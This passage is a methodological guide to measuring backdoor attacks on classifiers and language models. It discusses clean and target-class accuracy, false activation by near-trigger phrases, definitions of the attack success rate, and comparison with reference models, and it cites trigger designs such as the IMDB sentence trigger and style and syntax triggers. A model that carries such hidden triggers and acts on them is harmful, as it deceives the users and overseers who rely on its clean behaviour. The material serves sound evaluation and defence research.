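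With more classes, a drop in one class has even less effect on overall accuracy. Suppose a test set has 100 equally common classes and accuracy in one of them falls from 90% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point. If the test set has 10,000 images and overall accuracy is about 90%, separate tests of the two models could not reliably detect that drop. But the damaged class has 100 images, and the model now gets 60 of them wrong instead of 10, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

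Smaller drops in one class are harder to confirm. With 100 test images per class, an evaluator who doesn't compare results image by image can distinguish two models that are both about 90% accurate only if they differ by around 8 points. Anyone who checks 100 classes will find a few differences that large by chance, and correcting for the number of checks raises the threshold to about 15 points. An evaluator who suspects a particular class can mostly avoid these problems by naming it in advance and collecting more test images for it.

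Overall accuracy can also mislead when one class is much larger than the others. One dataset in *CatBack* consists of credit-card transactions, 99.8% of which belong to one class. A model that labelled every transaction legitimate would never catch a fraud, but it would score 99.8%, only slightly below the clean models' 99.87% to 99.95%. A backdoor could therefore ruin the model's ability to detect fraud while barely changing its overall accuracy. The damage would show up in its accuracy on the fraudulent transactions.

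### Accuracy on the target class

Accuracy on the target class is worth checking separately because the attack changes what the model learns about that class. Shejwalkar and colleagues report target-class accuracy, the share of clean target-class inputs that the model labels correctly, alongside overall clean accuracy and ASR. They attacked semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In one test on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, clean accuracy was 94.5% with and without the attack, but target-class accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.9%.

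High target-class accuracy can also be misleading, because a model that assigns too many inputs to the target class will get most of that class right while misclassifying more inputs from other classes. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) found this pattern in face-recognition models with an earring as the trigger. The models had difficulty learning a trigger at the edge of the face, and they often misidentified people without earrings as the target person. The researchers suspect that the models had learned facial features in the poisoned photos instead of the earring.

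An evaluator should therefore also count how many clean inputs from other classes receive the target label. Both figures come from a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the model gives each label to inputs from each class. If most of the backdoored model's extra errors have the same label, that label may be the target class.

### When the backdoored model scores higher

Backdoored models sometimes score higher on clean inputs than the reference model. When Gu and colleagues retrained their networks on Swedish road signs, the backdoored one scored 74.9% on clean signs and the ordinary one 72.7%. The backdoored network was more accurate on mandatory signs (69.0% versus 55.3%) but less accurate on warning signs (63.5% versus 68.1%).

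In one of Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.5% under attack. They suggest that the trigger gave the model an extra clue to the target class, which helped it learn that class better and raised its average accuracy. The figures for this test don't support that explanation. Target-class accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, which adds 0.01 points to an average over ten equal classes, so nearly all of the 2.4-point gain must have come from the other nine.

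Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation. In another test by Shejwalkar and colleagues, on SVHN, the clean model scored 85.4%, while a model subjected to an older attack scored 88.9%, even though the attack almost completely failed, with an ASR of 1.2%. They report the median of five runs for these datasets, and evidently even the median can vary by several points. A higher score is not evidence that a model is clean, and a small gain could come from this variation rather than the backdoor.

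### False activation

Even accuracy measured class by class covers only the inputs in the test set, so it can miss unintended behaviour on other inputs. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, notes that a trigger similar but not identical to the true one can still activate a backdoor, and that a backdoored model may also answer differently on some inputs with no trigger.

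Like inputs that contain a rare trigger, inputs that only resemble the trigger seldom appear in an ordinary test set, so errors on them barely lower clean accuracy. If one movie review in 5,000 includes a phrase that resembles the trigger, about five of the 25,000 reviews in the IMDB test set would include such a phrase.

Yang and colleagues proposed measuring false activation directly. They take a word or phrase that is not the true trigger, add it to every clean test input outside the target class, and compute:

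false-triggered rate = inputs that now receive the target label ÷ all inputs tested

They insert the phrase because too few test inputs contain it naturally. This also tests every phrase on the same inputs, so the rates are comparable. For a trigger sentence, they average the rates of several fragments that people might write.

Their trigger for IMDB reviews was "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend". Adding the full sentence made the backdoored model give the attacker's label to 95.97% of reviews. Adding only "I have watched this movie with my friends" did so for 94.41%, "I have watched this movie last weekend" for 92.65%, and "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" for 39.59%. A model without the backdoor gave that label to only 6% or 7% of reviews with these phrases added, so the backdoor caused most of the effect.

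Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's attention scores, which indicate how heavily it weighs each word. The backdoored model concentrated its attention on the trigger sentence, and even a fragment of that sentence received a large share. They also tested a second attack, in which the model was trained to respond only when three particular words from the sentence all appeared. The table gives results for both attacks in percent.

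| Data | ASR, full sentence | Weakest fragment | Strongest fragment | Average of five fragments | Average for the three-word attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 95.97 | 12.31 | 94.41 | 63.85 | 8.35 |
| Amazon reviews | 99.50 | 6.77 | 99.89 | 55.23 | 4.11 |
| Yelp reviews | 98.54 | 43.34 | 98.54 | 72.02 | 5.50 |
| Twitter comments | 99.98 | 69.26 | 99.42 | 88.00 | 8.89 |
| Jigsaw comments | 99.49 | 98.58 | 99.44 | 99.23 | 10.27 |

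On IMDB, the two backdoored models had clean accuracies of 93.41% and 93.49%, so the clean test did not show which backdoor misfires on common phrases and which seldom does. On the Jigsaw comments, even "Here are my thoughts" set off the misfiring backdoor more than 99% of the time.

The averages depend on which fragments the evaluator picks. On IMDB, the first three fragments average 75.55% and all five average 63.85%. Yang and colleagues found that the average changed little with seven or nine fragments, and concluded that five were enough. But an evaluator who chose the two weakest of the five would report 26%. Publishing the rate for every fragment and highlighting the highest is safer, since a user needs only one common phrase to discover the backdoor.

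The low rates for the three-word attack also depend on what counts as the trigger. Its words for IMDB were "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and other sentences that contained all three set it off about 96% of the time. Yang and colleagues treat this as an advantage because the attacker can vary the sentence, but a reviewer who happened to mention going to the cinema with friends at the weekend would also set it off. The near-trigger test could not detect this because its fragments never contained all three words.

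### Building a near-trigger set

An evaluator who knows the trigger can build a near-trigger set by leaving out parts of the trigger, reordering it, replacing pieces, and substituting similar everyday things. The evaluator should insert each variant into the same clean inputs from outside the target class. The set should also include an unrelated insertion of about the same length, because any odd addition may disturb the model. Before running the test, the evaluator must check that no variant meets the definition of the true trigger. If the model answers in free text, someone must also decide which answers count as the backdoor's behaviour.

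*BadEngram* (2026), an attack on the memory component of a language model, shows why testing one kind of trigger variant isn't enough. Its trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. Averaged over three seeds, with 2,000 test inputs for each, the exact trigger worked 96.60% of the time. Reversing the tokens reduced this to 0.12% and shuffling them to 0.08%, but the first five tokens alone set off the backdoor 79.75% of the time. An evaluator who tested only reordered tokens would wrongly conclude that the backdoor almost never fires without the exact trigger.

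Near-trigger results also depend on how much the evaluator alters the trigger. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports near-trigger results for backdoors in two models of DNA sequences, with two short sequences as triggers in each model. The four backdoors still worked 26% to 86% of the time after one letter of the trigger was changed at random, and 0% to 49% of the time after two letters were changed. A near-trigger set made only of two-letter changes would have missed most of the false activations in one of the models.

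Physical objects are harder to vary systematically, so *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* uses photographs of people wearing 26 everyday accessories, such as scarves, masks and headbands. When the trigger was a bandana, more than half of the accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. When the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, the accessories set it off 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did.

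The sunglasses result depended on the clean training data. Three of the ten people in that data wore eyeglasses, so the model had learned that glasses alone don't indicate the target person. The researchers removed those three people and trained new models. All 15 pairs of sunglasses then set off the backdoor every time, and the average rate for the other 26 accessories rose above 50%. The new models also had fewer people to tell apart, which may have contributed. Still, the false-triggered rate evidently depends on the model and its training data, so anyone who trains on different data has to measure it again, even with the same trigger.

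Some triggers have no clear parts to remove. In *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on systems that detect objects in video, the trigger is a spatial relationship between two objects that falls within set limits. The backdoor activated on 0.47% to 3.92% of frames outside those limits. In the video the researchers examined more closely, the false activations came from frames just outside the limits. A test set with more frames near the limits would have given a higher rate, and one with only frames far outside them would have given a rate near zero.

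Evaluators sometimes measure false activation on ordinary inputs instead. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used 5,000 general-purpose requests to test backdoors in language models that use software tools. Backdoors with one-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of requests, and those with triggers of four or five words misfired on 0.1%. These rates estimate how often users would run into the backdoor, if their requests resemble the ones tested. To get a similar estimate from a near-trigger rate, evaluators must multiply it by how often people write such inputs. For example, if one review in 5,000 contains the IMDB fragment that worked 94% of the time, the backdoor will misfire on about 19 reviews per 100,000.

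## Computing the attack success rate

Two evaluators can report very different attack success rates (ASR) for the same model, because the formula leaves several choices to them.

### What counts as success

The formula given earlier assumes that the attacker wants the same label for every triggered input. Gu and colleagues also tried two other goals. In their all-to-all attack on handwritten digits, each class had its own target, the next digit up. In another attack on road signs, they trained the network to give triggered signs a randomly chosen wrong label, and any wrong answer counted as a success. For a triggered input T(x) with true label y, the three rules are:

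one target for all inputs: f(T(x)) = t

a target for each class: f(T(x)) = g(y), where g(y) is the label the attacker wants for class y

any wrong answer: f(T(x)) ≠ y

The same model can have a high ASR under one rule and a low ASR under another. The broken classifier described earlier, which gives every input the target label, has an ASR of 100% under the first rule. In an all-to-all attack on ten equally common digits, it would score 10% because its output would match the attacker's chosen label for only one digit.

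The road-sign network trained on random wrong labels classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly, so its ASR under the third rule is 98.7%. With three classes, each sign has two wrong labels. If the evaluators had picked one of them at random for each test sign and required the network to match it, the same network would have scored about 49%. The third rule also counts ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. A network with no backdoor misclassified 18% of the triggered signs, so comparison with a reference model is even more important for a wrong-answer rate than for a targeted one.

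Some researchers also set a threshold ASR for calling an attack successful. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) require normal clean accuracy and an ASR above 50%. With 0.3% of the training data poisoned, AdapBlend, one of the attacks they tested, reached 51% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on Imagenette, so by their rule it succeeded only on CIFAR-10. The ASR itself is more useful than whether it passes the threshold, because an attacker who could try several inputs might be content with either rate.

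### Which inputs belong in the denominator

The test inputs should come from the classes the attacker wants to affect. Gu and colleagues' single-target attack on road signs was meant to make a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, and they measured it on stop signs. If they had also put stickers on warning signs, the score would have included behaviour the attack wasn't aimed at. Guo and colleagues tested Lotus, an attack designed to work on only one source class, so an average over all classes would make it look much weaker than it is.

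When an attack is meant to work on every class, careful evaluators leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, for the reason given earlier. Gupta and colleagues, for example, compute ASR only on test inputs whose true label is not the target. Excluding the other inputs matters for their results because two of their four datasets have only two classes.

The error from including target-class inputs is easy to work out. Let s be the share of triggered test inputs that already belong to the target class, and suppose the model gives all of them the target label. Then:

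measured ASR = (1 − s) × true ASR + s

The true ASR here is the rate on inputs from classes other than the target. With ten equally common classes, the target class's share of the test inputs, s, is 0.1. A perfect classifier with no backdoor then has a measured ASR of 10%, and a true ASR of 80% is measured as 0.9 × 80% + 10%, or 82%. With two equally common classes, a true ASR of zero is measured as 50%.

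| Share of test inputs already in the target class | True ASR 0% | True ASR 50% | True ASR 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100 equal classes) | 1% | 50.5% | 80.2% |
| 10% (ten equal classes) | 10% | 55% | 82% |
| 50% (two equal classes) | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The inflation is largest for weak attacks, so it misleads most when someone is trying to show that an attack failed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a pixel-pattern trigger meant to make a model classify images as birds. Their attempt to plant the backdoor by poisoning data alone failed completely, yet its backdoor accuracy stayed at 10%. They explain that this corresponds to random prediction, since 10% of the images really are birds. A model that ignored the pattern and labelled every image correctly would also score 10%.

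Many papers don't state whether they excluded the target class. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences on images, defines ASR as successful trials divided by total trials. Its results suggest that the trials included every class. One of the attacks, ESB, adds a module to the network that overrides the classifier's answer only when it recognises the trigger. When the trigger was 80% transparent, the module rarely recognised it, and ESB scored 10.3% on a dataset with ten classes and 1.0% on one with 100. An attack that does nothing would get almost exactly those scores if the target class were counted. One defence also cut the ASR of six attacks from between 93% and 100% to between 10.0% and 10.5%. The backdoors had probably stopped working altogether, but a reader could take those scores to mean that one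 triggered input in ten still worked.

Counting inputs that already belong to the target class can also distort comparisons between datasets. Pang and colleagues report that the BadNets attack scored 72.4% with ten classes and 64.5% with 100, and suggest that it is harder to force inputs from many classes into one. If they counted target-class inputs, the true rates were about 69.3% and 64.1%, and about a third of the apparent drop came from including those inputs.

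Unequal classes make the problem worse. *CatBack*, which presents an attack on tabular data, defines ASR as the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, without mentioning inputs that already had that label. On the credit-card data, one type of model had an ASR of 99.86% when the target was "legitimate", the label of 99.8% of the transactions. If the denominator includes those transactions, a model with no backdoor would score about the same. Removing them from the calculation would give a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 44%, depending on how the 99.8% was rounded. On census data, where the larger class makes up 76% of inputs, a reported ASR of 91% for that class could mean a true rate of 91% if the denominator excludes inputs already in the class, or about 62% if it includes them.

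There is some evidence that Tajalli and colleagues left the target class out. In their tests of a rival attack on the census data, one model gave the target label to only 2% of triggered inputs, although 24% of people in the data belong to that class. This would be unlikely if those people were in the denominator, unless the trigger made the model misclassify most of them. The paper should state which inputs were tested and how many came from each class, so readers don't have to infer this from other results.

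An all-to-all attack doesn't have this problem, because the attacker's label is always different from the true one. A classifier that was unaffected by the trigger and made no mistakes would have an attack success rate of zero.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to count sentences where they can't fully insert the trigger. The trigger in Gupta and colleagues' BITE attack is a set of words, and a language model suggests where each would fit naturally. In their example, "I don't like this movie" takes "just", "really" and "film" but not "and", "even" or "actually". Some sentences accept fewer trigger words than others. If the evaluator keeps these in the denominator, the ASR measures the success of the whole attack, including insertion, whereas dropping them measures how reliably the model responds once the trigger is in place. Both are reasonable, but the second rate will usually be higher.

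### How many separate inputs the score rests on

A large number of test inputs makes the measured success rate more reliable only if the inputs are reasonably independent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had few images of their natural triggers: 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of a striped wall. For each trigger, they kept three images out of the attacker's training data, made 1,000 randomly rotated and cropped versions of them, and measured how often the model classified these versions as birds.

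Testing the backdoor on about 333 rotated and cropped versions of each of three green-car images shows how well it withstands those changes. With only three cars, the score is much weaker evidence that the backdoor works on green cars in general. If the backdoor fails on one image, perhaps because the car is small or partly hidden, it will probably fail on most versions of that image. The score would then be near 67%, and a different choice of three cars might have given 100%.

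Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent inputs that would give equally precise results. If each original image has m versions, and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same image, then:

effective sample size = total inputs ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The 1,000 versions count as 1,000 separate tests if ρ is 0, but effectively as only three if ρ is 1. Bagdasaryan and colleagues don't report the correlation, but even a modest one would greatly reduce the effective number of tests. The table shows the standard error for a measured ASR of 90%.

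| Correlation between versions of the same image | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 0.1 | 29 | 5.6 points |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 points |

Even a perfect result would prove little with so small a sample. If a backdoor works on three out of three independent cars, the true success rate could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 successes out of 1,000, that lower bound rises to 99.7%.

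Bagdasaryan and colleagues' main finding, that a single participant can plant a backdoor, doesn't depend on a precise success rate. A jump from near zero to almost 100% is hard to attribute to a lucky choice of three images. The small sample matters more for finer comparisons, such as whether the striped-wall backdoor is stronger than the green-car one, since each has its own three images.

An evaluator with so few images could repeat the experiment, holding out different ones each time. Ten repetitions would test all 30 green cars, three at a time. If that is impractical, the evaluator can report a separate rate for each original image, which at least shows whether most of the failures come from one of them. The same caution applies to neighbouring frames of a video, several photographs of one person, or many sentences built from one template.

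A model's confidence on one input cannot replace testing on more inputs. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign "with 95% confidence". The 95% is the network's score for that one photograph, and as a measurement of ASR the result is one success in one trial.

### Success per input, per training run and over time

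If an attacker trains ten models, an average ASR of 50% can mean that each model responds to half of the triggered inputs, or that five models respond to all of them and the other five to none. In the first case, an attacker whose input fails can try another. In the second, half of the victims are safe from the attack, while it works every time against the rest.

Pang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models for each setting, tested each on 100 triggered inputs and published the average attack success rate (ASR). This is better than testing one model, but the average alone doesn't show whether the attack worked about equally well on all ten models or well on some and poorly on others. A reader would also need the lowest and highest ASR among the ten models, or the share of models above some stated ASR.

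Failed training runs can also disappear from the results. Gu and colleagues report that all 90 of their single-target digit attacks succeeded, but in some cases they had to change the training settings before training worked. They note that their attacker can do this because the attacker controls the training. The 100% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who can retry. Someone who poisons a public dataset usually gets one attempt, with settings somebody else chose, so the share of first attempts that work is more relevant for that attacker.

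Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that an attack can be dangerous without working every time, just as an ordinary security vulnerability matters even if attackers can't always exploit it and somebody eventually fixes it. By their standard, an attack succeeds if it sometimes plants the backdoor and the model then has high backdoor accuracy for at least one round of training. This standard is sensible for a defender deciding whether a threat exists, but it is too lenient for comparing attacks, because almost any attack that occasionally succeeds would pass.

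Bagdasaryan and colleagues compare attacks by their average backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. In their word-prediction task, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of the participants averaged 50%, while one who only poisoned data needed 2.5% of the participants to match that. The average depends on how soon the server first selects the attacker, how well the backdoor works after that, and how quickly it fades. With about 83,000 participants, 0.01% is eight people. The server picks 100 participants per round, so it has only about a 62% chance of picking any of the eight within 100 rounds. An average of 50% therefore probably reflects a backdoor that was absent in some rounds and worked very well in others. In their tests of defences, they instead measure accuracy after one round in which the attacker controls a fixed share of the participants, so those figures aren't directly comparable with the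 100-round averages.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the trigger and target the attacker chooses and on when the backdoor is planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that green cars were a less durable trigger than striped walls, and suggest that green cars are more like the images that honest participants train on. In word prediction, backdoors tended to fade sooner if the trigger was a common phrase or the word the attacker wanted predicted was rare, although even a poorly chosen one lasted more than 20 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds of training, backdoors planted very early faded quickly, while those planted after about round 1,000 tended to last. In the early rounds, the model is still learning patterns that all participants share, and the large updates overwrite the backdoor.

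Backdoor accuracy doesn't always decline steadily. In the image models, it dropped soon after the attack and then rose again. The attacker had trained slowly to stay close to the existing model, and most models close to the attacker's lacked the backdoor. Honest participants' larger updates first moved the joint model away from the backdoor, but later training often brought the backdoor back. An evaluator who tested only during the dip would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

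A single score can't show how ASR changes over time, so evaluators should plot ASR against the number of rounds and state when the attack took place. If they need a summary, they can give the peak ASR and the number of rounds before ASR falls below a level chosen beforehand.

The same issue arises when a user downloads a backdoored model and retrains it. Pang and colleagues measured ASR before and after retraining the whole network on clean data:

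| Attack | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 30.4% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 27.1% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 95.3% |

TrojanNN looks clearly stronger than BadNets before retraining and slightly weaker afterwards. Latent Backdoor, which was designed to survive retraining, loses less than five points. The right-hand column is more relevant to a user who plans to retrain a model.

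### Whether the score matches the harm

Many models don't output a single label, so evaluators have to invent a rule for what counts as the attacker's behaviour. A reasonable-looking rule can miss the harm. (Free-text answers raise the same difficulty in a more severe form.)

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on models that find lane markings in road images. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one fallen, and the aim was to make the car steer out of its lane. These models output a set of points along each lane boundary, so the attack success rate can't be computed by counting predictions of a target class.

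Han and colleagues first adapted the conventional score. For each boundary, they calculated the share of predicted points that lay close enough to the true line. They counted the attack as successful on an image if this accuracy fell by more than a set threshold when the cones were present. This ASR was very low for every model, although their own inspection showed that the attack worked on most of the images.

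They attribute this to the calculation, which covered every lane boundary in the image, while the attack affected only the lane the car was driving in. Suppose a road has four visible boundaries and the attack ruins detection of the two on either side of the car, so that the car leaves its lane. Averaged over all four, accuracy falls by only half as much as it does in the car's own lane, and might not reach the threshold. The attack would score zero if the rule required every boundary to fail.

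They replaced this score with the angle between the direction the car should take and the direction implied by the predicted lane. On clean images, the backdoored models' average error was between 0.5 and 2.7 degrees, depending on the type of model. With the cones present, it was between 18.5 and 25.7 degrees, compared with 0.8 to 3.1 degrees for models without the backdoor. A car that drives ten metres at 20 degrees off course ends up about 3.4 metres to one side, roughly the width of a lane.

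The angle is much closer to the harm, but its average doesn't show how often the attack works. An average of 23 degrees could mean that the car always swerves by 23 degrees, or that it swerves by 46 degrees half the time and otherwise drives normally. The formula also ignores direction, so a swerve to the right counts as much as one to the left, even though some of the attacks were meant to turn the car a particular way. The share of images in which the predicted path leaves the lane on the attacker's side would reflect both frequency and direction. Han and colleagues' introduction gives a success rate of "about 96%" without naming the measure, which is a good reason to look for the definition before quoting an ASR.

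### The trade-off between the two scores

Even with a well-chosen definition, one ASR and one clean accuracy describe an attack at a single setting. The attacker can often choose a stronger backdoor that lowers clean accuracy somewhat, or a weaker one that preserves it. Pang and colleagues object that most studies report only one pair of scores, which can't show how well an attack trades one for the other.

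Gu and colleagues' experiment with Swedish road signs, mentioned earlier, is an example of fuller reporting. They took a backdoored network trained on American signs, amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger by different amounts, and retrained each version on clean Swedish signs. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so lower accuracy on triggered signs is better for the attacker. The last column is the difference between accuracy on clean signs and accuracy on triggered signs.

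| Amplification | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 points |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 points |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 points |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

The first increase in amplification gave the attacker by far the best trade-off, lowering clean accuracy by 3.6 points and triggered accuracy by 11.9 points. Beyond an amplification of 50, accuracy on clean and triggered signs fell at about the same rate, so the gap between them hardly changed and the attacker was mostly just damaging the model.

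Any one row would be misleading on its own. From the top row, the backdoor looks weak but does not appear to reduce clean accuracy, since the network without a backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs. From the bottom row, it looks strong but conspicuous. Gu and colleagues highlight the setting of 20, which they describe as reducing clean accuracy by 3%. In their table, clean accuracy at that setting is 6.6 points lower than in the unamplified version and 4.4 points lower than in the network without a backdoor.

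Plotting clean accuracy against attack success, with one point for each setting, shows the strongest attack that still meets the lowest clean accuracy the victim would accept. A user who insisted on 70% would reject every setting above an amplification of 10, so the attacker could lower accuracy on triggered signs only to 49.7%. A user who accepted 65% would allow an amplification of 30, which lowers it to 40.5%. The same attack is therefore more dangerous to a less demanding user, which no single row of results shows.

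Curves also allow fairer comparisons. If one attack has a higher ASR than another at every level of clean accuracy, it is the stronger attack for any user who judges models by accuracy. If the curves cross, which attack is stronger depends on how much accuracy the user requires. Each point comes from a separately trained model, so small differences between curves may be due to chance. Gu and colleagues' table has no error bars, and the differences between its last two or three rows may not be reliable.

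Pang and colleagues drew curves of this kind for their attacks by varying the share of triggered examples in the training data, while keeping the loss of clean accuracy below 3%. All the curves bent sharply, so an attacker could raise the ASR a lot while losing disproportionately little accuracy. Pang and colleagues summarised each curve by the area under it. Unlike in many other fields, a smaller area is better here, because it means that the attacker gives up less clean accuracy to reach a high ASR.

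Pang and colleagues rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each attack, so an attack whose ASR rises from 10% to 20% could have the same curve as one whose ASR rises from 50% to 100%. The area therefore describes the shape of the trade-off, not the strength of the attack, and a reader also needs the original values at both ends.

Clean accuracy is sometimes the wrong thing to put on the other axis, because it barely moves. Guo and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 with two different shares of poisoned training data:

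| Attack | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | ASR, 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 0.3% poisoned | ASR, 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 92% | 100% | 93% | 99% |
| Freq | 92% | 99% | 92% | 70% |
| AdapBlend | 92% | 82% | 92% | 51% |

Pattern and Freq look equally good with 5% of the data poisoned, but with 0.3%, Pattern still works almost every time while Freq fails on nearly a third of inputs. Poisoning more data increases the risk that someone notices the poisoned examples, and clean accuracy doesn't measure that risk. It is therefore useful to plot ASR against the poison rate.

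Other attacks are limited by how visible the trigger can be. On a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs, Pang and colleagues tested seven attacks with a small opaque trigger, and all scored between 82% and 99%. With a larger trigger that was 80% transparent, six of the seven fell to between 11% and 12%, barely above the 10% floor for ten classes. The seventh, IMC, still scored 96.6%. Testing only opaque triggers would have made the seven attacks look nearly equal.

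## Separating the backdoor from what the trigger does anyway

A trigger can make a classifier with no backdoor give the wrong answer, for example when a sticker hides part of a road sign or an added sentence changes what a review says. Sometimes that wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted, and the attack success rate (ASR) counts these cases along with the ones the backdoor caused. To tell them apart, an evaluator computes the same rate for the reference model on the same triggered inputs.

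Gu and colleagues did this in 2017 for the road-sign attack in which any wrong answer counts as a success. The trigger was a yellow square, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network and signs | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network, no sticker | 87.8 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Reference network, sticker | 81.3 | 72.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 |
| Backdoored network, no sticker | 87.8 | 83.2 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
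| Backdoored network, sticker | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The reference network misclassified 10% of signs without a sticker and 18% with one. The backdoored network misclassified 98.7% of signs with a sticker, so roughly 10 points are ordinary errors, 8 are the sticker's own effect and 81 come from the backdoor. The sticker lowered the reference network's accuracy by almost 16 points on speed-limit signs, perhaps because it covered part of the number, but by less than 4 on warning signs.

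The correction matters more when the backdoor is weak. In the experiment with Swedish signs, the sticker lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points. Gu and colleagues point out that the reference network showed no similar drop, and its average accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. On warning signs, however, the reference network's accuracy fell by 17.3 points, compared with 22.6 for the backdoored network. About three-quarters of the apparent effect in that class would have occurred without a backdoor.

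### The attack success rate difference

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, turned this comparison into a metric. They studied attacks on text classifiers that rewrite the whole text instead of inserting a word. A style attack uses a manner of writing as its trigger, such as that of the Bible or Shakespeare, and a syntax attack uses a particular sentence structure. Both had very high published success rates and produce fluent text that filters have trouble catching.

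For each attack, they trained one model on clean data and another on the same data with some of it poisoned. They then ran both models on the same triggered test set and computed the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

ASRD = |ASR of the backdoored model − ASR of the reference model|

They call an attack's strength significantly overestimated if the reference model's ASR is more than a quarter of the backdoored model's. The table gives some of their results, in percent, for BERT, a language model they trained as a classifier. SST-2 contains sentences from movie reviews, OLID contains tweets that may be offensive, and AG's News contains news articles on four topics.

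| Data | Trigger | ASR, reference model | ASR, backdoored model | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Inserted word | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| OLID | Syntax | 3.76 | 99.19 | 95.43 |
| AG's News | Syntax | 6.02 | 94.09 | 88.07 |
| SST-2 | Syntax | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| SST-2 | Bible style | 79.98 | 94.70 | 14.72 |
| AG's News | Bible style | 83.27 | 97.64 | 14.37 |
| Hate speech | Poetry style | 88.55 | 90.04 | 1.49 |

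The Bible style had an ASR of 94.70% on SST-2, but this overstates the backdoor's effect, because a model that had never seen a poisoned example gave the attacker's label to 79.98% of the same sentences. On hate speech, poisoning the training data made almost no difference, with an ASRD between 0.2 and 4.6 points across four styles and three types of model. Shen and colleagues left this dataset out of their tests of defences because they did not think an attack with such a small difference could count as a backdoor attack.

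They conclude that triggers did not cause most of the misclassifications in either kind of attack. That is true of the style attacks in their data but not of the syntax attacks. On OLID, the reference model almost never gave the attacker's label, so nearly all of the 99.19% came from the backdoor. Even in the worst case for syntax, an older type of network on SST-2, the reference model's ASR was 47.59% and the backdoored model's was 93.08%. (The paper's own list of ASRD values for style attacks repeats the Bible figures for all four styles, so it is safer to calculate them from the two rates.)

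### Odd inputs and changed labels

Shen and colleagues give two reasons why a reference model so often gives the attacker's label. One is that rewriting produces text unlike anything in the training data, and any model is likely to make mistakes on such text. They used perplexity to look for it, and classed 21.1% of the SST-2 sentences rewritten as poetry as unusual.

The other reason is that rewriting sometimes changes the correct answer. One of their rewritten sentences reads "this is the great work of polanski", and the attacker's label for it was "positive". A model that outputs "positive" is correct, but its answer counts as a successful attack in the ASR. Shen and colleagues found such cases by automatically flagging sentences whose labels looked doubtful and then reading them.

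They don't report how many labels changed, so much of the effect remains unexplained. The reference model's ASR for the poetry style on SST-2 was 79.45%. Even if the model gave the attacker's label to every unusual sentence, those sentences would account for only 21 points. Changed labels would have to explain most of the other 58, unless something else is also involved.

Cui and colleagues tested similar attacks on BERT in the same year and got much lower reference rates for style. Their comparison of defences includes a model trained after every poisoned example was removed, which works as a reference. The table shows that model's ASR next to their similarity score for the triggered text. HSOL is a set of tweets, some of them hateful.

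| Data | Trigger | Similarity to original | ASR, reference model | ASR, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Inserted word | 93.0 | 12.3% | 100% |
| SST-2 | Inserted sentence | 83.8 | 15.4% | 100% |
| SST-2 | Syntax | 66.5 | 32.5% | 86.1% |
| SST-2 | Style | 59.4 | 29.0% | 77.3% |
| HSOL | Syntax | 40.2 | 7.7% | 98.2% |
| HSOL | Style | 66.0 | 3.8% | 70.4% |
| AG's News | Syntax | 44.7 | 5.0% | 98.1% |
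| AG's News | Style | 65.9 | 5.0% | 82.2% |

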